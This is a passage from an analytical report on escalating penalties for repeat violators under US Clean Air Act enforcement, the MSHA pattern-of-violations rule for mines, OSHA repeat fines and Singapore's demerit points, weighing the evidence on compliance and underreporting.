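| Average fine | $320 | $320 | $1,980 | $360 |
| Pollution damage | $1.53 million | $4.04 million | $1.53 million | $1.48 million |

Without escalation, pollution damage would be 164 percent higher if total fines stayed the same, and fines would have to rise by 519 percent to keep damage at its current level. Doubling the fines for high-priority violators would reduce damage by only about 3 percent, so most of the benefit comes from having some escalation at all.

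The first result is so large because plants stop fixing their violations. In the simulated current system, plants in violation invest in about 11 percent of quarters, but under flat fines with the same total they do so in about 1.4 percent. Because the total is fixed, the average fine for each plant in violation falls as their number grows, from roughly $6,500 a quarter to under $1,000. This further weakens the incentive to invest. A regulator that saw a third of its plants in violation would probably raise its fines, so the 519 percent figure may be more useful.

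If fines cost the regulator nothing, charging each violator for the extra damage it does would be better than the current system. It would cut pollution damage by 14 percent, but the average fine would be 173 times as high.

### How far to trust the estimate

The estimated effect of flat fines depends heavily on how much plants differ. When Blundell and colleagues assumed that every plant had the same costs, flat fines raised damage by only about 21 percent. The model with several types of plants fits the data better, since some plants invest repeatedly while others rarely do. But the simulated share of high priority violators, 30.8 percent, has a standard error of 14 percentage points.

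The study's pollution measure is another weakness. Most plant records lacked emissions data, so the researchers used the average for plants with the same status, region, industry and level of potential harm. A mining or drilling site in compliance does about $0.5 million of damage a quarter, and one with high priority status does about $5.1 million. The simulation assumes a site that stayed in violation under flat fines would pollute like today's high priority violators. Large, dirty sites are probably more likely to get that status, so the simulation may overstate the extra damage.

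The error could also go in the other direction. In the model, violations happen at random and plants in compliance make no decisions, so fear of the status can speed up repairs but never prevent a first violation. The model also leaves out small improvements in day-to-day operations.

The most important assumption for judging sanctions with memory is that violations are detected. The estimated model allows inspections to be imperfect, but the researchers treated plants' own reports as accurate and counted plants as compliant if regulators had not inspected them on time. They also assumed that changing the fines would not change how often a given kind of plant appears to be in violation. The simulation therefore cannot show whether escalating fines lead plants to hide more violations.

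They trust the reports because the penalty for deceiving regulators is far larger than the penalty for polluting. *When Threats Become Credible* (Blundell, 2019) offers some support for this. It found that the failure rates plants reported for stack tests, which are measurements taken inside a chimney, did not change significantly in quarters when regulators ran their own tests. This is reassuring about stack tests, but it provides little evidence about leaks that nobody tests for.

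### When the monitors are off

Evidence on outdoor air quality is less reassuring. Many of the monitors that measure particle pollution for the Clean Air Act run only one day in six, on a schedule the EPA publishes in advance. *Unwatched Pollution* (Zou 2021) used satellite data to measure particles every day and found that the air in monitored areas was worse when the monitors were off. The difference was largest when an area risked breaking the federal standard. Cities also issued more air quality warnings on monitored days, which suggests that local governments helped create the difference.

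Officials may also choose when a monitor runs. Mu, Rubin and Zou, in *What's Missing in Environmental (Self-)Monitoring*, found that one monitor in Jersey City collected a third fewer samples on days when officials had forecast bad air, and found similar patterns among monitors in 14 metropolitan areas. These monitors measure a city's air rather than emissions from individual plants, so neither study shows that high priority violators hide their pollution. But a missed reading can keep an area off the list of places that break the standard, where plants can face closer scrutiny.

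### The watch list

Escalation also depends on officials acting on the violations they find. The EPA Office of Inspector General's *EPA Oversight and Policy for High Priority Violations of Clean Air Act* (2009) found that after 270 days, states had not addressed about 30 percent of the high priority cases they led, and the EPA had not addressed 46 percent of its own.

The EPA tracked such cases on an internal watch list. It released recent lists to reporters after a records request, and the September 2011 list named 383 facilities, according to WXXI News (2011). The EPA soon began publishing the list, with a warning that the alleged violations were unproven.

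Evans (2016), in *The Clean Air Act Watch List*, estimated that a plant's chance of being in violation fell by 10 to 15 percentage points after it was placed on the watch list, and by 15 to 23 points after the list became public. Because the list was internal at first, the earlier effect probably came from regulators paying more attention, not from plants fearing publicity.

Both estimates rely on official compliance records, which is a problem because the list also put pressure on officials. Evans and Stafford (2019), in *The Clean Air Act Watch List and federal oversight of state enforcement*, studied the list as an informal way for the EPA to influence state agencies. A state could improve a plant's record either by making the plant fix its equipment or by closing the case too easily.

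### Higher penalties in Florida

Florida provides evidence from an actual policy change. In June 2012 the EPA reviewed the state's environmental agency and found its penalties for high priority violations inadequate. Florida then raised those penalties but barely changed the ones for other violators. Blundell compared Florida's manufacturing plants with those in Alabama, Georgia and South Carolina. Noncompliance fell by 31 percent among plants that had been high priority violators before the review, and by 43 percent among those that had been only ordinary violators. The second group would have paid the higher penalties only if its violations had become more serious, so the threat of those penalties seems to have improved its compliance.

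Emissions from Florida plants also fell, by roughly 31 percent, which suggests that the improvement went beyond compliance records. The drop is surprisingly large, though, given that most of the plants had been in compliance all along. It is also puzzling that compliance improved within a year of the review, while average penalties rose only from 2014. Blundell thinks the delay reflects how long penalties take to process, and inspections of high priority violators did increase from 2013. Blundell also cautions that memory cannot account for the whole effect, since a higher penalty for serious violations would deter some of them even if the regulator ignored a plant's history.

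### Plants that report themselves

The EPA's Audit Policy can waive much of the fine for plants that report their own violations. In *Coerced Confessions* (2008), Michael Toffel and Jodi Short found that plants were more likely to disclose a violation if regulators had recently inspected them or taken other enforcement action. Disclosure therefore seems to depend partly on the threat of detection.

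Their later paper *Coming Clean and Cleaning Up* (2011) found that regulators inspected plants less after they disclosed violations, and that the plants' compliance and environmental performance both improved. Fewer inspections could by themselves reduce the number of recorded violations, so the environmental result is the stronger evidence of improvement. Plants also chose whether to disclose, and those that did may already have been planning to improve.

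*Making Self-Regulation More Than Merely Symbolic* (2010) found that plants regulated under the Clean Air Act were much less likely to follow through on a promise to police themselves if they had poor compliance records, and more likely to if they were under heavy surveillance. Self-reporting thus seems to work least well for the repeat violators that escalating sanctions are meant to target.

### The program since 2014

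In 2014 the EPA narrowed the criteria for high priority status and abolished the watch list. The status still exists, and the public can look up which plants have it in an EPA database. In March 2025 the agency told its staff that enforcement should not shut down any stage of energy production unless there was an imminent and substantial threat to health. In a December 2025 memo, it told them to work with companies to reach compliance quickly before turning to formal enforcement.

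A plant that has just become a violator invests because it expects more inspections and larger fines if it does nothing. Blundell and colleagues inferred those expectations from how regulators behaved between 2007 and 2013. If plants now expect regulators to escalate less often, violator status will give them less reason to invest.

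## The pattern-of-violations rule in US mines

A 1977 law lets the Mine Safety and Health Administration (MSHA), the federal mine regulator, close parts of a mine that keeps breaking safety rules, but MSHA did not effectively use this power until 2011. Until then, American mine operators had good reason to doubt that regulators would escalate, and so had less reason to fix violations.

### How the sanction works

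The sanction depends on "significant and substantial" violations, those reasonably likely to cause a serious injury or illness. When an inspector finds one at an ordinary mine, the operator has to fix it by a deadline and pay a fine, but mining can usually continue. Once MSHA notifies the operator that the mine has a pattern of violations, the rules are stricter. If an inspector finds a serious violation within 90 days of the notice, everyone except the people fixing it has to leave the affected area until it is fixed. After that, every further serious violation closes the area around it, even if it is unrelated to the earlier ones. Closing even one part of a mine can cost millions of dollars, according to *MSHA's Pattern of Violations Authority* (Welzien 2011).

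The notice ends if 90 days pass without a closure order, or if inspectors examine the entire mine and find no serious violation. MSHA's *Pattern of Violations (POV)* (2021) lists the criteria for issuing a notice, which cover the most recent 12 months. A mine qualifies if it meets every criterion in either column.

| | First set | Second set |
|---|---|---|
| Serious violations | At least 50 | At least 100 |
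| Rate or negligence | At least 8 per 100 inspection hours, or high negligence or worse in at least 25% of them | No criterion |
| Closure orders and similar measures | At least 0.5 per 100 inspection hours | At least 40 |
| Severity of injuries | Above the figure for similar mines | No criterion |

A mine cited for eight serious violations per 100 inspection hours reaches 50 violations after 625 hours. If inspectors spend only 500 hours there, it ends the year with 40 and stays off the list, although it is no safer. The injury criterion is also weak because it relies on injuries that operators report. An operator who does not report a few severe injuries can avoid the first set of criteria entirely, and the second set applies only to mines with an extreme number of violations.

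Even a mine that meets the criteria may not get a notice. The Code of Federal Regulations' *Pattern criteria* requires MSHA to consider mitigating circumstances, which can include an improvement program the agency has approved. Operators can also anticipate a notice by using an online calculator that shows how close they are to the thresholds.

### Three decades without a sanction

In 1976, two explosions at the Scotia mine in Kentucky killed 23 miners and three federal inspectors. The mine had a long record of repeated violations, including poor ventilation, and Congress passed the new law the next year.

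MSHA then took almost 13 years to write the rules. It proposed a version in 1980, withdrew it in 1985 after complaints that it was complex and vague, and finished a simpler one in 1990. The Department of Labor Office of Inspector General's *In 32 Years MSHA Has Never Successfully Exercised Its Pattern of Violations* (2010) explains that the 1990 rules added two restrictions the law did not require. MSHA would warn an operator before issuing a notice, and it would count only final violations, not those under appeal. The industry supported the second restriction and the unions opposed it. Some commenters warned that operators would contest every serious violation to delay the sanction. MSHA replied that operators needed to know clearly which violations would count.

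For the next 17 years, district offices screened mines by their own methods and never put one on notice. Most district managers told the auditors that their offices had since destroyed the files. After 19 miners died in accidents at three coal mines in 2006, MSHA designed a national screening system. Three officials, including the head of the agency, tried different criteria until they had a list of mines they thought they could defend.

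MSHA sent its first eight warning letters under this system in June 2007, Claims Journal reported. A warned mine had to cut its rate of serious violations by 30 percent, or to the national average for similar mines, by the end of its next full inspection. An operator who submitted an improvement plan got more time. The plans ranged from one page to more than 80, and MSHA did not check whether operators carried them out.

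The auditors traced what happened to the mines that MSHA's software picked out in five rounds of screening from 2007 to 2009:

| Stage | Mines |
|---|---|
| Met the screening criteria | 89 |
| Received a warning letter | 68 |
| District manager recommended a notice | 9 |
| MSHA issued a notice | 1 |
| MSHA enforced the notice | 0 |

Ten mines got no letter only because managers had capped the number of mines each office would have to monitor. Of the nine mines that district managers recommended for a notice, six escaped because their citations were changed. In three cases the department's lawyers had doubts about defending the "serious" label, and in the other three the commission that hears operators' appeals modified the citations. One of the last three operators, Patriot Mining, already had its notice. It was the only one of 43 warned operations that had not "significantly" improved, according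 to Mining Monthly's *Patriot issued with violation order*.

The lawyers' changes resemble the leniency of restaurant inspectors when a score is near a grade cutoff. Officials looked most closely at whether a violation was serious when the decision could lead to the closure of part of a mine.

### Upper Big Branch

On April 5, 2010, methane and coal dust exploded at Massey Energy's Upper Big Branch mine in West Virginia, killing 29 miners in the deadliest American mining disaster in nearly 40 years. Welzien reports that the mine had received more than 500 citations and close to $900,000 in fines in 2009. Miners had evacuated it three times in the months before the explosion because of ventilation problems.

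Eight days after the explosion, MSHA announced that a software error had left the mine off its latest list of potential repeat violators. The inspector general's auditors then found more errors. When they corrected the program and ran it on data from May 2010, five coal mines joined the list and one dropped off.

The error may have mattered less than it seems. Being listed would have brought Upper Big Branch a warning letter, not a closure, and almost every warned mine met its target at the next inspection. New violations also took time to reach the record. On March 15 an inspector took samples of rock dust, the powdered limestone that operators spread to keep coal dust from exploding. The laboratory finished testing them two days after the disaster, and one of the eight samples it could test failed.

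### How appeals kept violations off the record

The Department of Labor Office of Inspector General ran MSHA's screening model with and without the restriction to final violations. Counting contested violations as well increased the number of mines on the list from 16 to 91, the largest effect of any change the auditors tried.

An operator could stay off the list by contesting only a few enforcement actions. Under the old criteria, an underground mine could be listed only if it had more than 20 final serious violations within 24 months and at least two final orders of the more severe kinds. Suppose inspectors cited a mine for 60 serious violations and issued three severe orders. The operator could avoid listing by contesting either 40 of the violations or just two of the orders, as long as those cases were still open when MSHA ran its screening.

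MSHA first tried a compromise. Starting in 2010, it counted contested violations in a preliminary screening but only final ones in a second review, according to Ogletree Deakins, a law firm that represents employers. A 2013 rule dropped both the restriction to final violations and the formal warning stage. The firm reported that operators were then contesting 59,000 violations, equal to about a third of the citations and orders MSHA had issued in 2009. Not all of these appeals were attempts to avoid a pattern notice, since a successful appeal can also reduce a fine.

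The law firm Ogletree Deakins objected to the new rule: "Whatever the inspector says a citation is—it is." The objection has some force, because the commission had modified citations at three of the nine mines that district managers wanted to put on notice. Under the 2013 rule, an operator could lose production over violations that a judge later dismissed. MSHA answered that Congress had meant the agency to rely on a mine's inspection history. Waiting for appeals avoids some mistakes, but it may leave miners exposed to the same hazards until the appeals are decided.

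### The agency's figures

After it began its reforms, MSHA reported that the number of mines meeting its screening criteria for further review fell from 51 in 2010 to one in 2015 and none in 2016. In August 2015, the U.S. Department of Labor's *Recent Pattern of Violations reforms by MSHA led to significant improvements* reported that serious violations had fallen 64 percent since 2010 at mines that had received a notice or a warning. The rate of lost-time injuries, those that keep a miner off work, had fallen 50 percent. A year later, the department's *No mines eligible for a Pattern of Violations, MSHA screening shows* put the declines at 66 and 55 percent.

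These figures do not show how much the rule achieved. MSHA picked the mines because they had just had a bad year, so regression to the mean would have improved their numbers anyway, and the agency gave no comparison group. US coal output also fell by about a third between 2010 and 2016. Mines that cut shifts or close have fewer violations, although this should affect injury rates less than violation counts. Operators reported the injury figures themselves, and they knew that a high severity score could help put them on the list.

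The agency also reported that serious violations fell 54 percent between 2010 and 2016 at the 200 mines with the most of them. If it followed the same 200 mines, regression to the mean explains some of the drop. If it chose the worst 200 mines each year, the drop mostly reflects changes in the industry as a whole.

The mines that MSHA left out because of its caps provide a better comparison, although an accidental one. The auditors could follow eight of the ten, and they counted how many met the targets that MSHA had set for warned mines:

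| Met a target | Warned mines | Listed mines that got no letter |
|---|---|---|
| After one inspection | 61 of 65 (94%) | 3 of 8 (38%) |
| After two | 56 of 63 (89%) | 3 of 8 (38%) |
| After three | 51 of 60 (85%) | 3 of 6 (50%) |

The first gap is too large to be luck, so the letters probably did reduce recorded violations. But the comparison group is tiny, and managers chose which mines to leave out rather than selecting them at random. The gap also narrowed as some warned mines got worse again. Some mines improved without any letter, and MSHA said that eight of the ten it had left out later lowered their rates of serious violations. Officials also knew which mines were under review. In one district the manager read every citation that inspectors wrote at those mines, which could have made inspectors stricter or more cautious.

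### Whether enforcement reduced injuries

Warnings that reduce violations help miners only if they also reduce injuries. *Interpreting MSHA Citations Through the Lens of Occupational Health and Safety* (Yorio, Willmer and Haight, 2014) examined whether more enforcement in one year led to fewer injuries in the next. The study covered more than 13,000 mines from 2003 to 2010 and adjusted for each mine's size, working hours and previous injuries.

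| One more of these in a year | Injuries the next year, 2003–05 | Injuries the next year, 2006–10 |
|---|---|---|
| Citation of any kind | −1.5% | −0.2% |
| Serious violation | −0.8% | −0.3% |
| Closure order | −0.8% | −0.2% |
| Citation for lacking a proper safety plan | −4.5% | −4.8% |
| Citation for not checking for hazards | −4.4% | −5.8% |
| Citation for not following up an accident or hearing loss | −18.5% | −10.1% |

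Yorio and colleagues call the effect of total citations, serious violations and closure orders negligible, but that is a little too pessimistic for the early years. The effects are per citation, and the average mine received 11 citations a year, which together would imply about 15 percent fewer injuries than if it had received none. For 2006 to 2010, the same calculation gives only about 3 percent.

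The last three rows suggest that citations help more when they make a mine look for hazards than when they punish it for having one. Yorio and colleagues think citations that prompt this search teach operators how to prevent accidents. The largest estimate is the least dependable, since inspectors issued only about one citation of that type per 50 mines each year. Dangerous mines tend to have both more citations and more injuries, which could hide part of a real benefit, and the researchers acknowledge that mines may underreport injuries. They also could not test the pattern rule, because MSHA enforced no pattern notices in those years.

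Gmeiner and Gmeiner (2022), in *Regulation Enforcement*, compared higher fines with more frequent inspections. Mining fines already depend on an operator's past violations. An operator pays more after ten or more violations within 15 months, and more again for breaking the same rule at least six times. In April 2007 MSHA raised its fines, and that October it promised to complete every inspection the law required, which it had previously failed to do.

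Mines did not become safer in response to the higher fines. After the October announcement, accidents fell by roughly 40 percent at surface mines and 20 percent at underground mines, but only where the local MSHA office had increased inspections by more than the median. The accident that killed nine people at Crandall Canyon in Utah in August 2007 may have frightened operators across the country, but that would not explain why accidents fell only in some offices' areas. However, the extra inspections came after fines had gone up, so they might have had less effect at the old level.

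Gmeiner and Gmeiner suggest that the fines may have been too small to deter violations, or that operators treated them as the price of breaking the rules. A closure order can cost far more than a fine, so their result does not mean that the pattern rule is useless. But it suggests that operators may ignore a heavier penalty if inspections are rare.

All of these studies rely on injury reports from mine operators. Morantz, Glickman and colleagues (2012), in *Designing a Pilot Program for Strategic Mine Safety and Health Improvements*, considered total injuries highly prone to reporting bias. Because deaths are rare, they also counted traumatic injuries, which are more common and which operators seem to report more reliably than injuries in general.

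Comparisons of union and nonunion coal mines depend heavily on the measure used. Union mines had significantly fewer traumatic injuries and deaths, especially among large mines. They also had longer and more frequent inspections, although this difference shrank as mines got bigger. But Morantz's *Coal Mine Safety: Do Unions Make a Difference?* found that union mines reported more injuries in total, most likely because miners report minor injuries more freely when a union protects them. A regulator that ranked mines by total reported injuries would therefore send extra inspectors to some of the safer ones. The pattern criteria use the severity of injuries instead of their number, which should reduce this problem but does not remove it.

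### The rule since 2021

MSHA issued seven pattern-of-violations notices between its 2010 reforms and August 2015. The sanction then went largely unused again. In 2021 the U.S. Department of Labor reported in *US Department of Labor finds none of the nation's mine operations met* that, for the seventh year in a row, no mine had met the criteria.

In December 2022, Morton Salt's Weeks Island mine in Louisiana received a notice for loose rock on ceilings and walls. The Atalco alumina plant in Gramercy, Louisiana, received one in July 2023 for leaks of material containing hazardous chemicals. The plant had already received a warning letter in 2012 under a previous owner, according to Claims Journal's *4 Mines Told They'll Face More Safety Scrutiny* (2012).

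Both notices were still in force in January 2025, according to *US Department of Labor releases 2nd Pattern of Violations screening in 2024*. By then, MSHA had issued 96 closure orders at Weeks Island and 106 at Gramercy. A recent inspection at Gramercy had found another 24 serious violations. The closures may have protected miners from particular hazards, but after a year and a half they had not brought Gramercy into compliance.

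One reason may be that a notice is so hard to end. Ogletree Deakins predicted in 2010 that release would be "extraordinarily difficult and very likely impossible." In the year to October 2023, inspectors found an average of 2.90 serious violations per 100 inspection hours at underground coal mines. If violations turned up at random at that rate, an average mine would have about a 6 percent chance of getting through a 100-hour inspection without one. In the laboratory test of Harrington's model, players with bad records broke the rules more often when they had little chance of regaining a good one. Mine operators still have a reason to comply, since each closure costs them money, but they may see little chance of clearing their record.

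MSHA has treated Mine No. 39, a coal mine in West Virginia, more leniently. Inspectors recorded 87 serious violations there over the same year, or 9.11 per 100 hours, according to Occupational Health & Safety's *MSHA Completes Second Pattern of Violations Screening for 2023* (2024). MSHA postponed issuing a notice. North American Mining reported that the mine met the criteria again in the next screening, but that the agency considered mitigating circumstances and decided a notice was not warranted.

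No mine met the criteria in the screening that MSHA released in January 2025. *MSHA Issues No Pattern of Violations Notices in Annual Screening* (Occupational Health & Safety, 2026) reported the same result for all 12,000 mines in the year to September 2026, the third year in a row without a new notice. *No Mine Operators have Pattern of Violations* (gHale, 2026) quotes MSHA head Wayne Palmer, who said that this result and the lowest injury rate ever, in 2025, signaled "continued progress." The injury rate depends on operators' reports. Fatal accidents fell by 30 percent in 2024, but 2023 had been unusually bad.

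An empty list could also reflect how MSHA counts violations. The agency screened mines twice a year in 2023 and 2024, but it described the latest screening as annual. With one count a year, a mine that collects 80 serious violations spread evenly between April and March would have 40 in each of two screening periods, fewer than the 50 needed. Operators who follow the calculator can also slow down or fix problems just before they reach a threshold. MSHA's violation data are public, so researchers could check for this by seeing whether unusually many mines finish the year just below 50.

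## Injury records and repeat penalties in other workplaces

OSHA enforces most US workplace safety rules outside mining, but it cannot close part of a factory because of the factory's bad record. Instead, it uses the violations its inspectors record to fine repeat violators more and inspect some of them more often. It also chooses inspection targets using the injury figures that employers record and submit. Insurers and clients use these injury records too.

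### Fines that depend on past citations

Under OSHA's *Field Operations Manual*, officials base a penalty on the gravity of the hazard, then adjust it for the employer's size, good faith and history. A violation counts as repeated if OSHA cited the same employer for a substantially similar hazard in the past five years, even at a different workplace. The window was three years until 2010, according to a summary by the law firm Fisher Phillips, *OSHA Issues Memorandum Announcing "Administrative Enhancements" to OSHA's Penalty Policies*.

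For employers with up to 250 employees, OSHA officials multiply the starting penalty by 2 for a first repeat violation and by 5 for a second, or by 10 if the area director thinks deterrence requires it. For larger employers, the multipliers are 5 and 10. The legal maximum for a repeat violation is $165,514, about ten times the $16,550 maximum for a single serious violation (OSHA, 2026).

The table shows the fines for a hazard with a starting amount of $14,187. It assumes that OSHA had never inspected the employer before the first violation and that the employer gets discounts only for size and history.

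| | 20 employees | 300 employees |
|---|---|---|
| First violation | $3,405 | $11,350 |
| First repeat | $8,512 | $70,935 |
| Second repeat | $21,281 | $141,870 |

The small employer keeps a 70 percent discount for size at every step, but both employers lose the 20 percent discount for a clean history once they repeat a violation.

OSHA made these discounts more generous in July 2025. Before then, an employer with 20 workers got 60 percent off for size, and an employer that OSHA had never inspected got no discount for its history. Under those rules, the small employer in the table would have paid $5,675 for the first violation and $11,350 for the first repeat. The change cut the first fine by 40 percent and the repeat by 25 percent, so fines now depend more on the record. OSHA's official notice, *Field Operations Manual (FOM)* (2025), lists only the larger discount for a good history. A trade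 group's summary, TRSA's *Updated OSHA Penalties and Debt Collection Procedures* (2025), adds that the surcharge for a bad history is now also 20 percent, up from 10.

The discount for employers that have never been inspected rewards them for a lack of information about their safety. Li and Singleton count about 36,000 federal inspections in 2015 and 43,000 by state agencies in 2016. With roughly 8 million workplaces, that is about one inspection per 100 workplaces a year. An average single-site employer therefore has about a 5 percent chance of another inspection within the five-year window. If it lets the hazard come back, the fine for a first repeat is $8,512, but the expected cost is only about $420. Repeat fines are a bigger threat to a retail chain, because a citation at one store counts against all the others.

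Employers also rarely pay the full amount. ISHN's *OSHA penalties won't increase in 2026* (2026) reports that the average federal fine for a serious violation is $4,678 after settlements. The legal maximums normally rise with inflation, but they did not in 2026 because a government shutdown prevented statisticians from producing the October 2025 price index that the law requires for the adjustment.

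### The severe violator list

Since 2010 OSHA has also kept a list of its worst repeat offenders. Under the *Severe Violator Enforcement Program (SVEP)* (2022), an employer goes on the list if inspectors find a willful or repeated serious violation, or an earlier one left unfixed, that is directly related to a death or to an accident that hospitalized at least three workers. Without a death or such an accident, inspectors must find two of these violations, both involving the gravest hazards. OSHA also lists every employer it fines separately for each instance of a violation.

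OSHA must then return within two years of the citation becoming final and look for related hazards as well as the original one. It posts the list online every quarter. An employer can leave the list three years after fixing the violations, or after two if it sets up a safety management system that meets OSHA's requirements. According to the trade publication Construction Dive, about 500 employers were on the list in 2022, when OSHA widened the criteria for inclusion and expected to add 80 to 100 more a year.

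Officials must judge each inspection separately when deciding whether an employer belongs on OSHA's severe violator list. An employer with one repeated violation at each of two inspections therefore does not qualify, unless someone has died or several workers have gone to the hospital. Past violations count only when they lead OSHA to label a new one "repeated." An employer comes off the list if its lawyers persuade OSHA to reclassify the violation, so it has a strong reason to bargain over the label as well as the fine.

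There seems to be no good estimate of the list's effect on workplace safety. Regression to the mean would distort a before-and-after comparison, and OSHA lists all employers that qualify, which leaves no similar unlisted employers to compare them with.

### Singapore's points for builders and factories

Singapore uses a penalty that many of its builders fear more than a fine. Construction companies there depend on migrant workers, and one with too many demerit points can't hire new ones. Ministry of Manpower's *Demerit point system* lists the points:

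| Event | Points |
|---|---|
| Fine settled out of court | 1 |
| Order to stop part of the work | 5 |
| Order to stop all work | 10 |
| Prosecution over a dangerous occurrence, a major injury or one death | 25 |
| Prosecution over more than one death | 50 |

Each point lasts 18 months. A company with 25 points can't hire migrant workers for three months. The ban lasts six months at 50 points, a year at 75 and two years at 100. At 125, the company also can't renew its current migrant workers' permits. The ministry dates points from its decision to prosecute, so a company can't delay them by appealing, as mine operators can in the United States. However, a company may serve its ban before a court has ruled.

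Singapore's points system for contractors has become stricter since it began in 2000. In the second stage of the original scheme, a contractor lost access to foreign workers if it collected more than 24 points in the 12 months after a warning letter, according to a Singapore Government press release. Out-Law News' *Tougher health and safety laws for Singapore construction* reports that a later reform removed the stages, extended the life of points from 12 to 18 months and applied the ban to the whole company rather than only to specific contracts.

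In October 2022 the ministry began giving a point for every fine. Previously, the first three had carried no points. It also raised the points for a prosecution over a major injury from 18 to 25, according to the Ministry of Manpower's *Workplace Safety and Health (WSH) Circular on Revised Demerit Points System* (2022). One such prosecution is now enough for a ban. HCAMag's *Rising number of worker deaths prompts government to name two firms sanctioned* reported that, around the same time, Singapore began barring contractors with 25 points from bidding on public construction projects for three months. Manufacturers joined the demerit system in October 2023.

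The ministry adds up points from all of a company's sites but does not divide them by the number of sites or workers. A contractor with 20 sites that receives one fine per site each year collects 30 points in 18 months and loses the right to hire. A contractor with a single site and five fines a year has seven or eight points, although its site is fined five times as often. The total is therefore a poor measure of how dangerous a company is, though using it may still be sensible if the aim is to get the attention of large companies.

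Workplace deaths, which are hard to hide, did not clearly fall. Singapore officially recorded 46 in 2022, 36 in 2023 and 43 in 2024. Construction deaths rose from 14 to 18 to 20 over the same years. These numbers are small enough for chance to explain most of the changes, and the government ran a special safety campaign from September 2022 to May 2023, so they are weak evidence for or against the points.

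Companies have some influence over this record too, because the ministry often learns of an accident from the employer. Until 2020, an employer generally had to report an injury only if the worker was hospitalized or got more than three days of medical leave. In 2016 a Singapore court suspended a surgeon for six months for giving a construction worker two days of leave after hand surgery. Leave that short could keep an accident off the record, whatever the reason for it. Since September 2020, employers have had to report any injury that leads to medical leave or light duties.

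### Studies of a single inspection

Most good research on workplace enforcement measures the effect of a single inspection. California's safety agency chose some workplaces in dangerous industries at random for inspection. *Randomized government safety inspections reduce worker injuries with no detectable job loss* (Levine, Toffel and Johnson, 2012) compared 409 of them with 409 similar uninspected workplaces, using insurance claims, not the employers' own injury logs. After an inspection, claims fell by 9.4 percent and their cost fell by 26 percent. There was no detectable change in sales, employment or the chance of going out of business.

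If claims fell by 9.4 percent and their total cost by 26 percent, the average claim became about 18 percent cheaper. If employers had merely hidden injuries, they would mostly have hidden minor ones, since a broken leg is hard to conceal, and the average cost of the remaining claims would have risen. So the inspections probably prevented injuries. In a review with the same title, the Department of Labor rated the evidence only "moderate," because the researchers did not know which workplaces had been in the draw but not selected, and had to choose a comparison group themselves.

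The later study of OSHA's national lottery did not have this problem. Its first results, described in Arnold Ventures' *A randomized controlled trial of workplace health and safety inspections*, were weaker. Among 13,251 workplaces, those the lottery chose had 3 percent fewer serious injuries over four years, a result that narrowly missed statistical significance. But OSHA inspected only about 80 percent of the chosen workplaces and inspected 24 percent of the others within three years, so inspections differed less between the two groups than planned. The 9 percent reduction that Johnson and colleagues published covers five years and measures the effect of an inspection itself. They also estimated that OSHA could have prevented up to twice as many injuries by predicting where inspections would help most, and nearly that many by predicting which workplaces would have the most injuries. OSHA's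 list relied on a single year's injury rate, which is partly luck.

Li and Singleton's study of the cutoff for that list comes closer to testing memory, because a workplace's recorded injuries determined whether it was inspected. They found fewer injuries in the first full year afterwards but no effect one or two years later, although those later estimates were imprecise. OSHA also sent a letter to employers above a lower cutoff, telling them that their injury rate was high. It had no measurable effect on injuries, whereas the letters to drivers in Quebec and Norway may have made drivers more careful. Drivers who get a letter are a few offenses from losing their licenses, but employers learn only that an inspection is slightly more likely.

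Li and Singleton also found that injuries leading to time off, lighter duties or a transfer fell by 1.6 per 100 workers after an inspection, while all recorded injuries fell by only about 0.6. Preventing one of the more serious injuries removes it from both counts, so the total should have fallen by at least as much. Li and Singleton suggest that inspections made injuries less severe, so that workers needed medical treatment but no lighter duties. Employers may instead have recorded similar injuries as less serious. The estimates are also imprecise, so the gap could be due to chance.

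Regression to the mean was also large. Recorded injuries fell by 47 percent over four years at workplaces above the cutoff, most of which were never inspected under the program, and by 26 percent across all workplaces.

### Studies of repeated violations

Ko, Mendeloff and Gray (2010), in *The role of inspection sequence in compliance*, followed manufacturing plants across 549,398 OSHA inspections from 1972 to 2006. Inspectors cited 28 to 48 percent fewer violations after the first inspection. The drop could mean that the threat of a repeat fine worked, that employers just fixed what the first inspector had found, or that inspectors wrote up less on return visits, as they did in Florida's restaurants. Ko and colleagues recommended giving first inspections priority over repeated ones, which suggests that most of the gain comes early, even though the fines keep rising.

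They also found that violations increased by only about 15 percent in total over the five years after an inspection. The timing of that increase could help test whether the threat of a repeat fine deterred employers. Until 2010 a citation stopped counting toward a repeat fine after three years, so if the threat worked, violations should have jumped in the fourth year. A steady rise would point to forgetfulness or staff turnover instead. Chandler used the same idea in a study of Quebec drivers, whose offenses rose once old points expired.

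Mendeloff, Gray and colleagues (2021), in *The re-occurrence of violations in occupational safety*, came closest to the question. They followed cited plants for ten years to see whether inspectors cited the same rule again. Rules with higher initial fines had more repeat violations. It is hard to believe that higher fines encourage violations, and Mendeloff and colleagues think inspectors may look harder for the hazards they consider most dangerous, which carry the highest fines. So this study can't separate an employer's conduct from an inspector's attention either.

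Publicity may have a larger effect than escalating penalties. In *Regulation by Shaming* (2020), Matthew Johnson used a regression discontinuity to study OSHA's policy of issuing a press release when a fine passed a cutoff, usually $40,000. After a press release, inspectors found 73 percent fewer violations at other workplaces in the same industry within five kilometers. Johnson estimated that OSHA would need 210 more inspections to improve compliance as much as one press release did. Because these workplaces were not the ones fined, the study measures general deterrence, not the effect of memory on repeat offenders.

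### Why an employer might leave an injury out

An injury on the log may lead to an inspection. Li and Singleton found that an inspection under OSHA's targeting program led to about five more citations and $6,156 more in fines, on average. Many clients also refuse to hire contractors with high injury rates. In most US states, an employer's insurance premium depends on its claims over about three years, a practice economists call experience rating.

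Suppose that every $1,000 in claims adds $500 to an employer's premium in each of the next three years. If a worker hurts a shoulder and the treatment and lost wages come to $10,000, the claim costs the employer $15,000 in higher premiums. But in most states, a claim that involves medical care and no lost wages counts at only 30 percent of its value. If the employer found the worker a desk job right away, and the treatment alone cost $8,000, the claim would add only $3,600. Light duty can help a worker recover, but the discount also gives employers a reason to bring people back before they are ready.

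The penalty for leaving an injury off the OSHA log is small by comparison. The *Field Operations Manual* treats recordkeeping violations as "other-than-serious," with a maximum fine of $16,550 unless the violation is repeated or willful. A federal appeals court ruled in 2012 that OSHA has six months to cite an employer for failing to record an injury, and in 2017 Congress overturned a rule that would have extended this to more than five years. Insurers remember a claim for about six times as long as OSHA can cite an employer for a missing entry. If the chance of an inspection is 1 percent a year, the expected fine for a hidden injury over those six months is at most about $83.

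### How many injuries are missing

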